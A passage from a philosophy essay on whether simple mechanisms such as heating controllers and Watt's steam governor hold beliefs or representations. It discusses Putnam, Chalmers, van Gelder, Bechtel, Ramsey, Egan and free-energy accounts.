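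He accepts that such impossibly large fakes show that his definition needs a further condition. He also worries that requiring separate regions is too strict, because ordinary computers move the same item of data around in memory. But these problems are peripheral to the account. The wall almost certainly isn't running WordStar, and whether something runs a complex program doesn't depend on anyone's interpretation. Chalmers allows that computation is observer-relative in a weak sense, because most objects run several simple automata and an observer can choose which one to describe, though her choice doesn't affect whether any of those descriptions is true.

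Bishop (2002), in *Counterfactuals cannot count*, relies on a weaker result than Putnam's, namely that over a finite period every open system goes through the same series of states as an automaton executing a program. This is a threat only if what a system would have done in other circumstances is irrelevant to its mind. That may be arguable for conscious experience, but it seems much less plausible for belief, since part of expecting rain is being disposed to stop expecting it if the sky clears.

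### Are the belief maps like Putnam's mapping?

A belief map for a regulator resembles that trick in that the observer chooses how to label the system's states. But Virgo and colleagues require the map to be consistent for every internal state and every reading, not only for those that occur on one run.

A clockwork controller that alternates between h and c and ignores its sensor will behave exactly like the heating controller forever if both start in h with the room at 1. But the map on which h means "0 or 1" and c means "exactly 2" is consistent for the heating controller and not for the clockwork one. A reasoner who thought the temperature was 0 or 1, heated the room and got a low reading would conclude that it was now 1, but the clockwork controller would move to c, which means "exactly 2" on this map. The low reading never occurs on this run, but the map still fails because of what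 the controller would do if it did.

This protection is incomplete because the consistency condition allows any response to a reading that the attributed beliefs rule out. For example, if h means "exactly 1" and c means "exactly 2", a low reading in h is ruled out, and the map is consistent for both controllers. So we can attribute the most precise beliefs to a device that does not respond to its surroundings. Chalmers's conditions have no such exception, because they cover every transition in the program.

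The theorem also assumes that someone has correctly described the system as a machine with certain states. Someone could use Putnam's trick at that earlier stage, and we would need something like Chalmers's conditions to rule it out.

The more important difference is that a belief map doesn't require any part of the agent to correspond to any part of what it believes. Suppose a detective has three suspects and three possible weapons. She keeps a notebook with one page for the suspects she hasn't ruled out and another for the weapons. Each page always has at least one of its three entries left, so it has seven possible states, and the notebook has 49. A second detective has a dial with 49 positions and a table that gives the next position after each clue. An observer can attribute exactly the same beliefs to both detectives, because a belief map assigns a set of possibilities to each state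 as a whole.

William Ramsey, Stephen Stich and Joseph Garon argued in 1990 that our ordinary idea of belief does require separable parts. (This Ramsey is not the Frank Ramsey who measured beliefs by bets.) Suppose the first detective searches the kitchen. She might do it because she suspects the cook, or because she thinks the killer used a knife. Even if she holds both beliefs, we normally assume there is a fact about which one led her there. We could test this with the notebook by erasing the weapons page and seeing whether she still goes to the kitchen, but we couldn't erase anything in the dial that would remove one belief and leave the other.

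This is probably the best argument that a theorem about regulation leaves out something essential to belief. But the requirement can be made too strict. Brains may store many beliefs in overlapping networks of cells, and few people would conclude that humans believe nothing if neuroscientists failed to find a separate region for each belief. Being able to change one belief without changing all the others seems to matter, whether or not each has a place of its own. Separable parts aren't enough for belief either, since an office computer has plenty of them. Chalmers describes his account as the easy half, and says the harder half is to show that minds arise from this kind of organisation.

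### What the arms of a steam governor represent

The argument about simpler mechanisms has centred on the steam engine governor, which James Watt adapted from windmill technology during the industrial revolution. Steam engines tended to speed up and slow down as the fire and the load changed, which was a problem for factories that needed a steady speed. In Watt's governor, the engine's flywheel turns a vertical spindle, from which hang two hinged arms with a metal ball on the end of each. As the spindle turns faster, the balls swing outwards and the arms rise. A linkage from the arms to the steam valve closes the valve as they rise and opens it as they fall, so the engine gets less steam when it runs too fast and more when it runs too slowly.

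At a steady speed, the angle θ between the arms and the spindle satisfies

cos θ = g / (l Ω²),

where g is the acceleration due to gravity, l is the length of the arms and Ω is the speed of the spindle in radians per second. With arms half a metre long, a spindle turning about 45 times a minute holds them at 30°, and one turning about 60 times a minute holds them at 60°. Below about 42 turns a minute, they hang straight down.

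The philosopher Tim van Gelder used the governor in 1995 to challenge the idea that thinking is computation. A computer could do the same job by repeatedly measuring the speed, comparing it with a target, calculating how far to move the valve, and moving it. It would need symbols for the speed and the target. Van Gelder claimed that Watt's governor uses no representations, and that it is a better model of the mind than the computer.

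He thought it was misleading, though tempting, to say that the angle of the arms represents the engine's speed. Engineers explain the governor without mentioning representations. The arms and the engine also affect each other continuously, and the speed directly determines how the arms accelerate, not their angle. When the speed changes, the arms take time to settle, and until they do, the angle is not a reliable guide to the speed.

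Bechtel, in *Representations and Cognitive Explanations* (1998), replies that engineers' explanation involves representation if it relies on one thing standing in for another and on something else using it for that reason, whether or not they use the word "representation". He divides the governor into three components that work on different principles. Steam pressure and the load determine the flywheel's speed, the speed determines the angle of the arms through centrifugal force, and the angle determines the valve opening through a mechanical linkage. The speed doesn't act on the valve directly. The governor works because the valve responds to the angle, which goes up and down with the speed.

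On this account, a representation needs a user as well as something to represent, and here the user is the valve. Bechtel also follows Millikan in holding that a representation doesn't have to be accurate. A radiation alarm that has only ever given false alarms still represents radiation leaks, because its purpose is to signal them. So he could say that when the arms lag behind the engine, they briefly misrepresent its speed.

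Many people still find it odd to say that the arms represent anything. *Representation in Dynamical Systems* (2021) suggests that this is because all the governor's parts interact by force. We are used to representations that have effects because someone reads them, whereas the arms simply push the valve. This explains the reaction but doesn't justify it, since the parts of a computer or a brain also affect one another only physically.

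### A governor that makes predictions

Baltieri, Buckley and Bruineberg (2020), in *Predictions in the eye of the beholder*, show that we can even describe the governor in the language of the free energy principle, as an agent that predicts what it will observe and acts to make the prediction come true.

In their description, the governor observes the angle of its own arms. It "believes" that this angle reflects a hidden state of the engine plus some noise, and that the hidden state tends to return to a certain value, θ₀. If we assume that it expects this return to be very fast, its best guess about the hidden state settles at θ₀ almost at once. All that remains is for it to act on the difference between the observed angle and the expected one, at the rate

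−a b (θ − θ₀),

where a reflects how much the governor trusts its observations and b reflects how its actions affect the angle. Baltieri and colleagues set a to k/I, where k is a constant relating the arms to the engine's torque and I is the flywheel's moment of inertia. They set b to sin θ₀. The result is exactly the standard engineering equation for how the engine's speed changes when it is close to steady running.

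Baltieri and colleagues say it would be a category mistake to look inside the governor for this model, because the noise and the very fast return are assumptions the modellers made. They don't conclude that the governor makes predictions, just as a physicist who calculates the force between two electrons doesn't conclude that the electrons calculate it. They also mention that we could equally treat the engine as the agent and the governor as its environment, as we could with the room and the heating controller.

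Their example shows that fitting a description in terms of prediction means little, especially when the modellers choose the constants to make it fit. It doesn't refute Bechtel, though. Baltieri and colleagues accept in a footnote that the angle of the arms stands in for the engine's speed in his sense. The arms are real parts of the machine, and we could clamp them in place to check that the valve then stops responding to the engine.

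The two accounts agree on every movement of the machine but disagree about what in the governor is like a belief. For Bechtel, it is the angle of the arms, which changes with the engine's speed. In the predictive description, the angle is only evidence, and what is like a belief is the governor's expectation, which stays at θ₀ whatever the engine does.

*A continuity of Markov blanket interpretations under the Free Energy Principle*, a reply to Bruineberg and colleagues, suggests a way to tell when a model is more than a description. It says that the governor is a model of its environment from an observer's point of view, but doesn't have a model. We are justified in saying that a system has a model if this hypothesis leads to new, testable predictions. For example, if a rat has a map of a maze, we might expect it to take a short cut it has never used when its usual route is blocked. Saying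 that the governor has a model leads to no such prediction, because the engineering equation already covers everything the governor does.

### Doing a job by representing

In *Representation Reconsidered* (2007), William Ramsey turned this sort of dissatisfaction into a general demand, which he calls the "job description challenge". Someone who says that an inner state is a representation has to explain how it works *as* a representation in the system. It isn't enough that the state responds to one thing and causes another. A gun's firing pin moves when someone pulls the trigger, and its movement fires the bullet, but we gain nothing by saying that the pin represents the trigger.

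Ramsey thinks many supposed representations fail this test, including cells that simply respond to a feature of the world. He doesn't think it helps to add that evolution or learning gave the cells their role because they respond to that feature. This may explain how they got the role, but the role could still be no more than that of a switch.

Maps and models meet this requirement better. Ramsey adapts an example from the philosopher Robert Cummins that goes roughly as follows. Two toy cars have to get through an S-shaped track between walls. The first has rods sticking out of its sides, and when a rod touches a wall, it turns the wheels the other way. The second has an S-shaped groove inside it, and as the car moves forward, a pin moves along the groove and turns the wheels. The rods are like the firing pin. The groove works as a map, because the car gets through only if the groove's shape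 matches the track's. On a track with different bends, the second car would crash for the same reason that a traveller with the wrong map gets lost.

The heating controller seems to fail Ramsey's test, since h looks like a switch that links a low reading to the heating. The look-up machine fails too, because its tree is at best a map of possible conversations, not of the things those conversations are about.

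The line between switches and maps is less clear than it seems in the toy car example. The philosopher Alex Morgan objects that simple detectors also match what they detect. The governor's arms rise to larger angles at higher speeds, and the governor works because of this match, so the arms look like a very simple map.

One way to answer him is to ask whether the state can guide the system when the thing it represents isn't acting on the system. The groove contains the next bend before the car reaches it, and a detective can make plans about the cook while the cook is in another town. The arms can pass information about the engine to the valve only through the engine's present and very recent effects on them. This distinction is useful, but it comes in degrees, since even the heating controller stores its last reading for one step.

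### Real computation with a convenient gloss

Frances Egan agrees that we should look for real inner mechanisms, but doubts that we will find content in them. One of her main examples is David Marr's theory of early vision. According to Marr, the visual system begins by applying a mathematical operation to the pattern of light on the retina. The operation smooths the pattern and picks out places where the brightness changes sharply. In our surroundings, these are often the edges of objects, so we say that the resulting states represent edges.

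Egan treats the mechanism and the mathematical function it computes as part of the theory proper. She calls the talk of edges a "gloss", which helps us see how computing this function enables an animal to find its way around. If the same mechanism were in a creature with very different surroundings, or were part of a creature's hearing, it would compute the same function, but we would describe its states as representing something else. In her most recent statement of this view, *Deflating Mental Representation* (2025), she holds that the structures that carry content are real and play a causal role. She denies that any special relation ties each structure to its content, and thinks we assign contents for practical, explanatory reasons.

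This suits the heating controller well. The controller stores its latest reading and acts on it. "The room is cold" is a gloss that explains why doing so keeps people comfortable, and if a plumber wires the controller to a tank, "the water is low" becomes a better one. The gloss has to fit what the controller is connected to and what we want to explain, so it isn't arbitrary.

Egan's view is therefore close to conventionalism about content, but not about mechanisms. It works only if Chalmers, or someone with a similar view, is right that the computation is real. It also faces the regress of observers if we apply it to everyone, including the theorists who choose the glosses.

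A mechanism may not even determine which function it computes. For example, suppose an electronic component has two inputs and one output, and its output voltage is high only when both inputs are high. If we take high voltage to mean "true" and low voltage to mean "false", the component computes "and". If we swap the two meanings, its output is "false" only when both inputs are "false", so it computes "or". Nothing in the component makes one interpretation correct and not the other. Often the rest of the machine doesn't either, because we can reverse the meaning of every voltage in it at once.

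### The vehicle and its content

Philosophers distinguish a belief's vehicle, the physical state that carries it, from its content, which is what the believer takes to be true. When someone writes "the butler did it", the ink is the vehicle and the claim is the content. Looking inside a system mostly gives us evidence about vehicles.

Suppose we open the heating controller and find the vehicle, a relay with two positions, one for h and one for c. All 25 of the belief maps we started with were already defined on those two positions, so finding the relay doesn't exclude any of them. We still don't know whether h means "exactly 1", "0 or 1" or nothing definite.

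A more complicated mechanism helps more in choosing between interpretations. When we see how the detective's notebook guides her search, we have good reason to reject the interpretation on which she is always totally uncertain. What is written on the first page determines whom she follows, and we can't explain this if the page has the same content whatever is written on it. Ramsey's demand rules out the interpretation for a similar reason, since a state with no definite content can't help her by matching the world.

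But even from a complete description of the notebook and its rules, we couldn't work out which marks stand for which people. If we swapped "cook" and "butler" throughout our interpretation, the marks would still be related to one another in the same way. To find out that a certain mark stands for the cook, we also need facts about how the mechanism is connected to the world, such as that she crosses the mark out when the cook turns out to have an alibi, or that she goes to the cook's room because of it.

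Looking inside the frog gives a similar result. Millikan and Neander could agree about what triggers the signal and what uses it, and still disagree about its content. Egan could say that the content depends on what we want to explain. Someone studying the eye might prefer "small, dark, moving thing", while someone studying how frogs survive might prefer "food".

However, some findings about the frog's inner workings could favour one of these answers. Suppose it stopped snapping at lead pellets after swallowing a few, and we could trace the change to a process that compares what it expected to swallow with what it got. The frog would then be treating its snaps as mistakes, which would be a good reason to say it had taken the pellets for food. That reason would come from how the frog works, not from what we were trying to explain.
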